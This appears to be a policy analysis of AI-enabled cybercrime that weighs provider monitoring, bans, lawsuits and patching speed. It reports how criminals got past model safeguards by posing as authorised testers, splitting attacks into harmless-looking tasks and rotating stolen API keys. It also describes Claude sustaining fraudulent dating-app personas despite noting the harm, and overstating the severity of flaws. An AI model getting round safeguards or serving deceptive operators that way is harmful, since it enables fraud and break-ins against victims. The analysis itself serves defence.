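An agent that breaks into a network must choose each step based on the results of the last, which is much harder than writing an email. In November, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reported that both state hackers and cybercrime groups were increasingly using multi-agent systems. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes one such system that attacked without human input, but through flaws that already had fixes. Its targets were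 therefore organisations that had not installed the updates.

An open-weight model may be enough to attack victims like these, as the joint tests of Kimi K3 suggested. It may not be enough against better-defended networks, since only closed models have broken into AISI's hardest simulated network.

Even so, Aaron Walton of the security company Expel says in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, from July, that hackers are still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open-weight models. For now, providers can therefore observe and block some attackers who might manage without their models.

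Agents also fail for reasons that have little to do with the model. Amazon found records of an AI tool that suspected China-linked hackers had used to attack universities. Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, reports that one attempt failed after 148 actions over 16 hours, and another failed after more than six hours of trying over 30,000 combinations of login details. A stolen password might have helped these attackers more than a stronger model. Getting paid is another problem. Walton suspects that an AI agent that largely ran a ransomware attack made up the bitcoin address for the payment.

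### Finding new flaws

A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker knows about it or has a fix. Finding one and turning it into a working attack has usually required rare skill, so a frontier model could help criminals most here.

In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day attack program that it believed criminals had developed with AI. Several well-known criminal groups were planning to use it against many organisations at once. The program exploited a flaw in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web browser. The flaw let an attacker who had a valid username and password skip the second step of a login, such as a code sent to a phone.

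Google had high confidence that a model helped both to find the flaw and to write the attack. The script contained tutorial-style explanations, detailed help menus and a severity score that a model had apparently invented. The type of flaw was also consistent with a model's help. The programmer had written an exception that contradicted the tool's own login rules. Ordinary scanners tend to miss such contradictions because they mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of data, but a language model can read the code and infer what the programmer intended.

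The style of the script is good evidence that a model wrote it. The evidence that a model found the flaw is weaker, because a person could have noticed the contradiction and asked a model to write the script. Google said it did not believe the criminals had used Gemini, but it didn't explain why. It could have checked its own usage records, though it does not mention them. Fortune (2026) reports that Google also thought the criminals were unlikely to have used Claude Mythos.

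If Google is right, the criminals did not need the most restricted model of the time. They may have used another provider's model or an open-weight one, so we can't tell from this case whether ordinary safeguards failed. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' mistakes in setting up the program probably got in their way, and Google alerted the maker of the targeted tool, which released a fix.

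Tests by the security company Forescout suggest that, in early 2026, the choice of model mattered more for exploiting flaws than for finding them. Forescout gave eight models two exercises of each kind. All eight found the flaws, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 completed both attacks. GPT‑5.3‑Codex refused to attempt either.

Forescout then gave each model five attempts to find a serious flaw in an old version of real network software. Opus 4.6 succeeded three times and once found an unreported flaw that Forescout's own analysts had missed. Kimi K2.5 reported false flaws all five times. An open-weight model that matches the frontier models on exercises may therefore still be well behind on real software. But DeepSeek's much cheaper open-weight model found a known flaw once, and a criminal who can afford many attempts may need only one success.

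The difference is probably larger for well-protected software. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) describes how XBOW, a security company, used a publicly available OpenAI model to combine three flaws in Chrome into an attack that could run code on Windows. The work took six days, and the headline gives the value of the result as $250,000. An attempt to attack Chrome with the open-weight GLM‑5.3, however, failed despite heavy spending. The comparison is imperfect because the two projects used different methods. XBOW's staff are also experts.

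Much of the world's software is far easier to attack than Chrome. In one of the university break-ins that Amazon investigated, the attackers' AI agents found a zero-day in a program for labelling medical scans. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that the agents were writing files to the server within about 11 minutes. The program required no login by default, failed to check where it saved uploaded files, and had its last release in 2024. Amazon did not establish who was behind the attack, but a criminal could look for similarly neglected software and would probably not need the strongest model to find it.

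| Crime | Likely value of frontier access | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mass phishing | Very low | Good: a large field experiment with small open-weight models |
| Phishing of a few valuable targets | Low to moderate | Weak: human experts beat small models, but no large test of a current frontier model |
| Romance and other long scams | Low | Fair: many interviews and one very small experiment |
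| Voice and video impersonation | Very low | Fair: listening tests, but no measure of money lost |
| Routine malware | Low | Fair: samples of real malware and studies of forums |
| Break-ins to weakly defended networks | Low to moderate, and falling | Fair: simulations and a few real attacks |
| Break-ins to well-defended networks | High | Good in simulations, weak for real crime |
| Zero-days in neglected software | Moderate, and falling | Weak: few cases, and uncertainty about the models |
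| Zero-days in browsers and other well-protected software | High | Fair: tests by experts rather than criminals |

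## What do monitoring, bans and lawsuits achieve?

Access controls can help defenders even when they fail to keep criminals out. A romance scammer who polishes messages with ChatGPT could manage with a weaker model, so blocking the scammer would prevent little fraud. But while the scammer uses ChatGPT, OpenAI can see the requests. It can ban the account, warn the victims and pass evidence to the police.

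Nobody can monitor an open-weight model running on a criminal's own machine. Investigators may find traces of it on a victim's network, but usually only after a break-in. The provider of a hosted model can sometimes act while an attack is still being prepared. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an alleged China-linked espionage group that used Gemini to design a system for automated break-ins. The group was still trying to build it when Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved.

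Most of the public evidence on how well this works comes from the providers themselves.

### An extortion campaign

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude Code searched for weak points, helped the criminal move through networks and sorted the stolen files. It also studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, typically $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin.

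The criminal had given Claude Code standing instructions that presented the work as authorised security testing. An identity check would not have exposed that lie, but a month of ransom notes was strong evidence against it. Anthropic banned the accounts, began to develop a classifier for this kind of activity and shared technical clues with partners. It did not explain what first drew its attention, whether any victim paid, or what happened to the criminal. The ban came too late to protect the 17 organisations, and nobody knows how many others it protected.

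### An espionage operation

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins and estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

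The hackers told Claude that they worked for genuine security companies, and they divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Safeguards that judged one request at a time missed the pattern. The sustained activity eventually gave the operation away, which is an argument for monitoring accounts as well as filtering requests. (Relays weaken this kind of monitoring because they mix many people's requests.)

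Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, alerted affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It did not say when the operation began, so we can't tell how long it ran before anyone noticed.

The bans may not have ended the spying either. Anthropic saw signs that the group had handed its access to victims' networks to other teams once it had what it wanted. Those teams could presumably stay inside a network without using Claude, so by then a warning to the victim was more useful than a ban.

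### The cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are not typical of misuse.

| Operation | Known duration | Reach before Anthropic stopped it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | One stolen API key in use for about three weeks | Data from about 200 customers of one software company and thousands of customers of another | Bans, and work with victims and authorities |
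| Attacks on European political organisations by one French-speaking activist | About a month | 42 targets, at least 14 of them breached | Anthropic stopped the activity |
| Russian espionage | Not given | More than 20 targets, and email stolen from at least eight organisations | Anthropic stopped the activity |
| Espionage and research into new flaws by a Chinese-speaking group | Not given | About 50 targets | Bans and extra monitoring |
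| A network of more than 20 deceptive dating apps | Two weeks of observation | At least 25,000 people | Bans, and details shared with other AI companies, Apple and Google |

Some of these attacks were too fast for a ban to save the first victim. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from first access to bulk theft at a software company within hours. In the campaign Google reported in September, criminals used an AI framework to steal thousands of credentials in less than six hours. John Hultquist of Google told SiliconANGLE that such criminals "will gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to". A provider that takes a week to investigate can still protect the victims a criminal would have reached in the following month, but it can do little for the first ones except warn them.

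The activist avoided notice for a month by rotating among stolen API keys, so that the requests blended in with the owners' requests. Anthropic's monitoring eventually exposed the campaign. But an unfamiliar pattern of use is much harder to spot on an account that a busy company already uses for similar work than on a new one.

To recognise the dating apps' fraud, someone had to compare the accounts and see the business behind them, which a provider can do but its model can't. Claude played more than 4,700 invented people and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, while the apps told customers that every match was human. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service, and nothing within a single conversation revealed that the operator was charging people under false pretences. Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange that Anthropic sampled, even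 in some where it had noted the harm in its reasoning.

Providers can also learn from monitoring what criminals want. One Russian-speaking criminal, who had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial companies, attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model. The criminal tried more than a dozen routes, and all of them failed. Anthropic presumably learned this because the attacker was using Claude in the attacks. The warning METR received that hackers might be seeking frontier access now seems more credible.

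Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in the report involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. This gives only modest support to the providers' claim that they can keep their best models away from criminals. Fable was available for less than three months of the period, so criminals had little time to misuse it, and the report covers only misuse that Anthropic noticed and chose to include. It would not necessarily mention the forum users who gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in April, because they reportedly did nothing harmful with it.

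### The misuse nobody sees

A provider can list the operations it stopped but not the ones it missed. It has a commercial reason to appear vigilant, and it holds the records others would need to check its claims. In the 2025 espionage case, for example, outsiders could not verify Anthropic's estimate of how much of the work Claude did.

The 2026 report is easier to check because it gives internet addresses, domain names and other technical details for several groups, which other defenders can search for in their own records. Some of the findings also have outside support, since Microsoft had described in July the same hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic attributed to the Russian group. This evidence makes it more likely that the operations happened as described, but it doesn't show how many others there were.

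Anthropic learned of at least one operation only because of a tip. A campaigning group that investigates the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner reported an account that was producing daily propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. The operation was political rather than criminal, but it shows that a user can misuse Claude routinely without triggering an alert that leads to a ban.

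*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers the largest published set of cases. The three Anthropic researchers studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared each account's activity with a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. They also gave each account a risk score out of 100, based on the user's apparent intent and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or potential harm.

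About two-thirds of the accounts had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network, and these accounts had the highest average risk. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

That increase may mean criminals were getting more from AI, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection could explain part of it. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and did not give the total number of bans. Their analysis appears to treat each account as a separate person, so somebody who returned after a ban could be counted twice. It is useful as a description of the misuse Anthropic caught, but we can't use it to determine whether Anthropic caught most of the misuse that occurred.

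A provider could estimate how much it misses by comparing two independent ways of finding misuse. Suppose that automated monitoring finds *A* criminal operations, tips from outside reveal *B*, and *m* operations appear on both lists. The estimated total is then

*A* × *B* / *m*.

As an invented example, if monitoring found 100 criminal users, tips revealed 40, and 20 appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 200. The provider would have identified 120 and missed about 80. The true total would probably be higher, because the estimate assumes that the two kinds of detection are independent, and a careful criminal is likely to avoid both.

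Another approach is to hire testers to imitate criminals without telling the monitoring team which accounts they use. This would measure what share of those accounts the team catches, and how quickly, for the methods the testers imitate. Both approaches would miss some forms of misuse, but either would be more informative than another list of successes.

### Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

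Besides closing accounts, a provider can go to court. The best-known example is Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139, which resold access to AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service.

The group used Microsoft customers' credentials that had been exposed in public sources, according to The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme*. Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) reports that members bypassed the services' safeguards, then sold access along with instructions for making harmful content, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The group's buyers were therefore getting both a stolen account and a way around the model's refusals.

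Microsoft sued in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. Security Affairs reports that the complaint was against ten people whom Microsoft had not yet identified. The court issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website connected to the group.

The seizure gave Microsoft more to investigate. After the court unsealed the case in January 2025, some members blamed one another, and participants in the group's channels published personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. In late February Microsoft amended its complaint, as it announced in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), to name the four people it described as the main developers of the tools: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. These were accusations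 in a civil lawsuit, not criminal convictions.

CyberScoop reports that Microsoft had also identified one participant in Illinois and another in Florida. Microsoft withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations, and was preparing to refer the case to authorities in the United States and abroad.

The lawsuit identified people, which a ban could not do. About two months after suing ten unknown people, Microsoft had named four and located two more. That could discourage sellers who had assumed they were anonymous. But the lawsuit required a court, a team of lawyers and a group careless enough to leave a trail, so a provider could hardly do the same for every seller.

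It is less clear what happened to the group's customers. The wider trade in stolen AI access had grown and become better organised by early 2026. A lawsuit against one seller could still have reduced that seller's business, or deterred a few others, without noticeably affecting the market as a whole.

Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing* reports that Google also went to court, where a federal judge in New York barred an alleged Chinese operation from using Gemini and other AI tools for text-message scams. An American judge has little direct power over people in China, and criminals who ignore fraud laws may well ignore an injunction. The useful part of the order in Microsoft's case was that it let the company take over a website without the group's cooperation.

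### Banned users who come back

Microsoft describes its work against cybercriminals as "often continuous, not one-and-done". It argues that each disruption still harms criminals, who lose income and have to rebuild at greater risk. The extent of the harm depends on how quickly they can return.

Some banned users return quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic investigated a platform that gave life-science researchers covert access to Claude from countries the company does not serve. It banned the accounts involved and worked with partners to take down the relays. The operator had access again within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary subscriptions under new identities. Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude on a huge scale, had two large pools of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic soon moved to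 the second.

Neither of these was an ordinary criminal. A company with engineers and a large budget can prepare a second pool of accounts in advance, which a lone fraudster probably can't. But 龙 reports that some sellers replace banned accounts for free, so a fraudster who buys from them leaves the seller to bear the cost of a ban.

Whether a seller can afford that promise depends on how long accounts last. Suppose a buyer pays $6 a month, the price implied by the largest advertised discounts, and a provider bans each account after an average of *T* days. The seller must supply about 30/*T* accounts a month, so to break even each one can cost no more than

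$6 × *T* / 30.

If accounts last 30 days, the seller can spend up to $6 on each. If they last three days, the limit falls to 60 cents. Faster bans can therefore make guarantees unprofitable even if the provider never identifies a buyer. But a thief who collects keys automatically may spend less than 60 cents on each, in which case selling them would still be profitable even if they were banned after three days. Some sellers may also not intend to honor their guarantees.

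Criminal software can also be designed to survive bans. Google Threat Intelligence Group examined the Android malware that uses Gemini to decide where to tap. It found that the operator can send the malware a new API key while it runs, so revoking one key would not disable it for long. Google disabled the assets behind that malware.

### Do bans push criminals towards weaker tools?

A banned criminal may open another account, move to a different provider, download an open-weight model or do without AI. Criminologists call this displacement. The ban merely delays the criminal if the replacement is as good as the original, but it may keep preventing harm for months if the replacement is worse.

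A ban can prevent far more attacks by forcing a criminal onto a worse tool than by briefly interrupting the work. If a criminal attacks 17 organisations a month, as the extortionist of 2025 may have done, a five-day interruption prevents about three attacks. Six months with a tool half as effective prevents about 51. Both estimates assume a steady pace of attacks, and the second would shrink every time a better open-weight model came out.

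Anthropic's 2026 cases include several examples of displacement, although most involve safeguards rather than bans and none involves ordinary criminals. Staff at Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.3, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up because its safeguards spoiled the results. They switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought both had weaker safeguards. The other company's model may have been just as capable, so Fable's safeguards partly moved the problem to a competitor.

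The operator of the life-science platform similarly switched to more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse, and tested the system to make sure these requests did not reach Claude by mistake. In another case, a researcher studying dangerous bird flu viruses used only Anthropic's weakest models, because the safeguards on stronger ones blocked such work. Anthropic judged that this had limited the help the researcher received, most of which was clerical. Of the three examples, this one is the most favourable to the providers, since the user ended up with a worse tool and still left a record. But it is only one case, and Anthropic was judging its own models.

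Some ordinary criminals also appear to be switching models. Check Point Research found forum users installing open-weight models to avoid bans. Most disliked the results, but open-weight models have improved since then, so a ban issued now may hinder criminals less than one issued a year ago.

This evidence does not measure how common displacement is, because the providers describe particular users who moved and the forum studies describe what groups of people discuss. To measure it, researchers would have to follow the same criminals before and after a ban and record how many returned, how long that took, which model they used next and how many victims they reached.

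No single provider can collect all of that, because it cannot track users who leave. Several providers could compare technical clues about banned accounts to see who reappears elsewhere, under rules that protect honest customers. They already exchange such clues to stop particular operations. Records from seized relays would also help, because a relay's operator can see which models its customers choose after a provider cuts off access. Security companies could add evidence from victims by checking whether attacks from a banned group's known servers stopped, slowed or continued as before.

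Comparing criminals' activity before and after a ban could still mislead, because a provider is more likely to ban them during a burst of activity, which might have ended anyway. A better study would compare similar criminals whom the provider caught at different times by chance, perhaps because a new classifier reached some accounts a few weeks before others. If those banned earlier attacked fewer victims over the same months, including victims they reached with other tools, that would be good evidence that the bans prevented crime.

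## Is the head start long enough to fix software?

Delaying criminals by a few months prevents break-ins only if defenders fix some software vulnerabilities in the meantime. AI has made vulnerabilities much easier to find, but writing and installing fixes still depends mostly on people, who fell behind in 2026.

### Where the adaptation buffer comes from

Toner introduced the idea of an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a response to a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous AI away from malicious users indefinitely. Toner agreed about the danger but thought the remedy would fail. Training the best model costs more every year, but matching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a gaming chip only a couple of years later.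 A government that wanted to keep a fixed level of hacking ability out of criminal hands would therefore have to watch a growing number of people, with less and less success.

Toner therefore proposed treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as a limited time to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued for reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread, as well as trying to limit its spread.

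Toner defines the buffer as starting when people can clearly foresee a capability, which may be before any model has it, and ending when the capability is widely available. Access controls try to lengthen the buffer by delaying the capability's spread, but better forecasting would lengthen it too. The preparations need not involve AI. Toner's examples include teaching the operators of critical infrastructure what to expect and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. Toner also warned that the buffer might be too short, or that a new technique might suddenly make models already in public hands much better at hacking.

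Defenders had a fair amount of warning that AI could find software flaws. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a committee of the US Congress that an AI system had found and repaired a flaw in a common database program in the summer of 2024. A year later, researchers at Berkeley used models to find 15 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and Google's Big Sleep agent found about 20. Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, argued that the models of 2026 should not have surprised anyone. If that is right, the buffer for finding flaws began at least a year before Project Glasswing, and most defenders didn't use the first part of it.

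### From a flaw to an installed fix

Someone has to find a flaw, confirm that it is real and tell the people who maintain the software. The maintainers write and release a fix. Everyone who runs the software then has to install it, and until they do, they are no safer than before.

They may even be less safe, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what the maintainers changed. GLM-5.3 has already turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks. Once a fix is released, attackers may work out how to exploit the flaw before users install it.

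Anthropic publishes figures for most of these stages. They cover its own search for flaws in open-source software, which it runs alongside the work of its Glasswing partners. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
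| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed, to Anthropic's knowledge | 629 |
| Fix installed by users | Unknown |

The first number is the least informative because, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines it, it counts every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone checked them. The reported flaws also include 3,225 that went to maintainers without an outside review, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

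Evidence about the last stage has to come from elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) describes the annual breach report from the telecoms company Verizon, which covered 13,000 organisations. They had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the American cybersecurity agency's list of those that attackers are known to use. The year before, the figure was 38%. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. (If only 26% were fixed, that median presumably leaves out the rest, so the typical wait was longer.)

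This slowdown happened because there were more flaws to fix. Security Point Break (2026) reports that the number of flaws across the machines in Verizon's data rose from 296 million to 527 million in a year, counting a flaw once for each machine that has it. Organisations made about 30% more preventive fixes than the year before but still fell behind. AI did not cause the slowdown, because the data predates the surge in AI-assisted flaw-finding.

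ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) summarises Verizon as finding that attackers can now compromise systems within hours, when they used to need months. This describes how fast attackers can be, which may be quite different from how soon they exploit a typical flaw. According to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*, 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software flaw, more than with any other method.

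These delays use up much of the buffer. The software industry conventionally keeps a flaw secret until 90 days after its discovery or about 45 days after a fix, whichever comes first. If the maintainers take the full 90 days and a user takes another 43, the user is protected 133 days after the discovery, or a little over four months. The measured open-weight lag in hacking is four to seven months. Users can just about patch a flaw in time if it is found on the first day of the buffer, but probably not if it is found in the third month.

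Some fixes arrive much sooner. In May, Anthropic reported that maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. But by then they had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The average could hardly include the unfixed flaws, so it favours those that were easy to fix.

### What Glasswing has produced

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) also lists 1,596 flaws reported and 97 fixed as of 22 May. Between then and 2 November, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers fixed about 23. The number of reported flaws without a known fix roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

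That comparison is a little unfair, because many of the reports were only weeks old in November. The older reports are a better test. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, at least 60% of those early reports had no known fix more than five months later.

Some of the reports will never lead to a fix, because what they described was not a security flaw. By May, Anthropic had sent 1,129 reports without an independent check. The count of fixes also misses some that maintainers make without announcing them. The true fix rate is therefore higher than the count suggests, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion, since several maintainers told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down.

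The harshest public assessment is *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. VulnCheck counted 217 fixes, with only 15 added since early September, in Anthropic's ledger, a public list that covers less than a fifth of the possible flaws. Anthropic's summary page showed 421 fixes in September and 629 in November, an increase of 208. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed the mismatch in September and could not reconcile the two counts. Anthropic has not explained the difference, but the ledger alone is a poor basis for saying that fixing has almost stopped.

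VulnCheck also found that the ledger had two duplicates, or flaws that someone else had also found, in September and more than 1,600 in November. A duplicate is good news if the other finder was a defender, because the flaw was already on its way to a fix. But a criminal can probably also find a flaw that two honest researchers can find independently, so the duplicates are also a sign that Anthropic can't count on secrecy while reports wait in a queue.

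VulnCheck also linked 442 entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. It concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. But we would expect the same number if defenders had fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, or if criminals were busy with easier targets, so the number doesn't help much in deciding whether the programme works.

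Claude also tends to overstate how serious its findings are. Among flaws for which the ledger gave both Claude's and the maintainers' ratings, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. When nearly everything is marked urgent, maintainers who are already short of time waste some of it working out what to fix first.

In October, Anthropic started a service that sends findings to open-source projects that opt in, without having outside firms check each one. VulnCheck points out that this moves the checking to the maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six, all of low severity, while nine were still pending. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* lists curl among the projects that ended their bug bounties (payments to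 outsiders for reporting flaws) because they could not handle the volume.

Glasswing's partners have probably done better, though outsiders can't check. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic says partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. Anthropic's open-source work added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were of high or critical severity. Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. It did not say how many of the 129,000 the partners had fixed. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own software quietly, and that these repairs never appear in the public counts.

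Some individual companies have had success. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. One release from Palo Alto Networks had over five times the usual number of fixes.

Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for companies that want to scan their own code, fixed over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, or about 700 a week, compared with 23 a week in the open-source programme. Anthropic says this is because the companies were repairing code they owned, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The customers were also using Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy. At least for ordinary flaws, having staff who can change the code seems to matter more than having a restricted model.

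### Is Mythos really better at finding flaws?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) distinguishes finding flaws from writing attacks that exploit them, two skills that the announcements had treated as one.

To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT‑5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI attributed some people's judgment that the two models were equal partly to results from an early version of Mythos Preview and partly to tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

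Meserole argued that progress was on trend, but his evidence was mostly about programming and finding flaws, where the trend held up fairly well. The ability to exploit flaws jumped, so defenders had less warning of it.

The gain in finding flaws was much harder to establish. Epoch AI found that serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's free credits probably also led the organisations to search much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The start-up AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

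Curl's experience also suggests a modest gain. Other AI tools had already checked its code before Mythos Preview did. The model reported five problems, of which one was a real flaw, and a minor one. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantages in this kind of work were fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. (Claude can have improved at judging severity and still exaggerate it, as Garrity found.)

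This is fairly favourable to access controls. If ordinary models find most flaws, defenders outside the programmes lose less than they might fear, and the controls mainly withhold the skill in which the restricted model is far ahead. That skill is most useful to criminals just after a fix comes out, when the flaw is public and most machines still have it. Once the skill spreads, how quickly organisations install fixes will matter even more.

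### A worked example

A simple model shows how the length of the head start and the speed of fixing interact. All the numbers are illustrative.

Suppose that on the day a new model appears, defenders learn of every flaw it can find, and that they fix half of the remaining flaws every *h* months. Criminals get an equally good model after *L* months. By then the number of open flaws has halved *L*/*h* times, so the share still open is

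2^(−*L*/*h*).

After a five-month head start, 18% of the flaws are still open if *h* is two months, and 56% if *h* is six months.

Now suppose that a share *p* of attackers had access from the start, through stolen accounts, for example. Those attackers found every flaw open. The average share open at the moment an attacker gains the ability becomes

*p* + (1 − *p*) × 2^(−*L*/*h*).

| Who has early access | Half fixed every 2 months | Half fixed every 6 months |
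|---|---|---|
| No attackers | 18% | 56% |
| A tenth of attackers | 26% | 61% |

When impostors get early access, defenders lose more if they fix software quickly, because the head start was worth more to them. Keeping out every impostor therefore gains relatively little where defenders are slow.

Only the ratio of *L* to *h* matters in the basic formula, so fixing flaws twice as fast has the same effect as doubling the head start. With *h* at six months, either change would cut the open share from 56% to 31%. A provider can't easily double the open-weight lag, since it depends largely on what other developers do. Halving the time to fix is also difficult, but the experience of Claude Security's customers suggests that those who own the code can do it.

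Anthropic's open-source figures allow a rough guess at *h*. If at least 60% of the reports from before late May were still open in November, *h* was more than seven months, and a five-month head start would leave over 60% of the flaws open. False reports and unannounced fixes make this estimate too pessimistic, but it also counts a flaw as closed when a fix is released, before most users have installed it.

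The model omits several things that would make the result worse. Programmers keep writing code with new flaws, defenders miss some flaws that criminals can then find, and AI-written fixes can introduce flaws of their own. Some machines also never get updates. If a fifth of all machines don't, the open share with *h* at two months is 34% instead of 18%, and no amount of extra time could bring it below 20%.

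A low average can also understate the risk, because an attacker may need only one open flaw. If a company's network had ten serious flaws, each with an independent 18% chance of still being open, the chance that at least one was open would be 86%.

Other omissions make the model too pessimistic. Defenders can fix the most dangerous flaws first. They can also protect a machine that still has a flaw by keeping it off the internet or requiring a second proof of identity at login. Anthropic recommends such measures because they don't depend on any single fix arriving in time.

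### Is restriction worth the trouble?

On 22 June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned business leaders that they expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* quotes the agencies as saying that AI lowers barriers for attackers and shortens the time between when a flaw is discovered and when it is exploited. The agencies asked businesses to patch faster, tighten controls on who can enter their systems, and prepare for incidents, according to Digital Watch's *Five Eyes agencies urge action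 on AI cyber risk*.

The warning came during a debate about whether restricting models was still worthwhile. Earlier that month, Ee and Kraprayoon had argued that it was, provided that someone used the extra time. They compared restricted access to a pandemic lockdown. China's lockdowns suppressed Covid-19 for two years, but its vaccines were weaker than Western ones and too few old people took them, so a wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended. Software defenders could waste their time in the same way if the software in hospitals and water utilities stays unfixed while access to the models is restricted.

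They suggested two ways to decide who gets help first. One is to start with cloud companies and security firms that already serve thousands of customers, since improving their products would help those customers too. The other is to start with the power, water and transport systems whose failure would hurt the most people. They also wanted engineers to work inside weak organisations, and governments to promise to buy defensive tools that meet a set standard, so companies have a reason to build them.

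The figures support their main point. By November, Anthropic had about 28,000 possible flaws that no outside firm had reviewed and no maintainer had received. A sixth month of searching would have added to this backlog without protecting anyone. Money for maintainers, or for people to install updates, would have done more.

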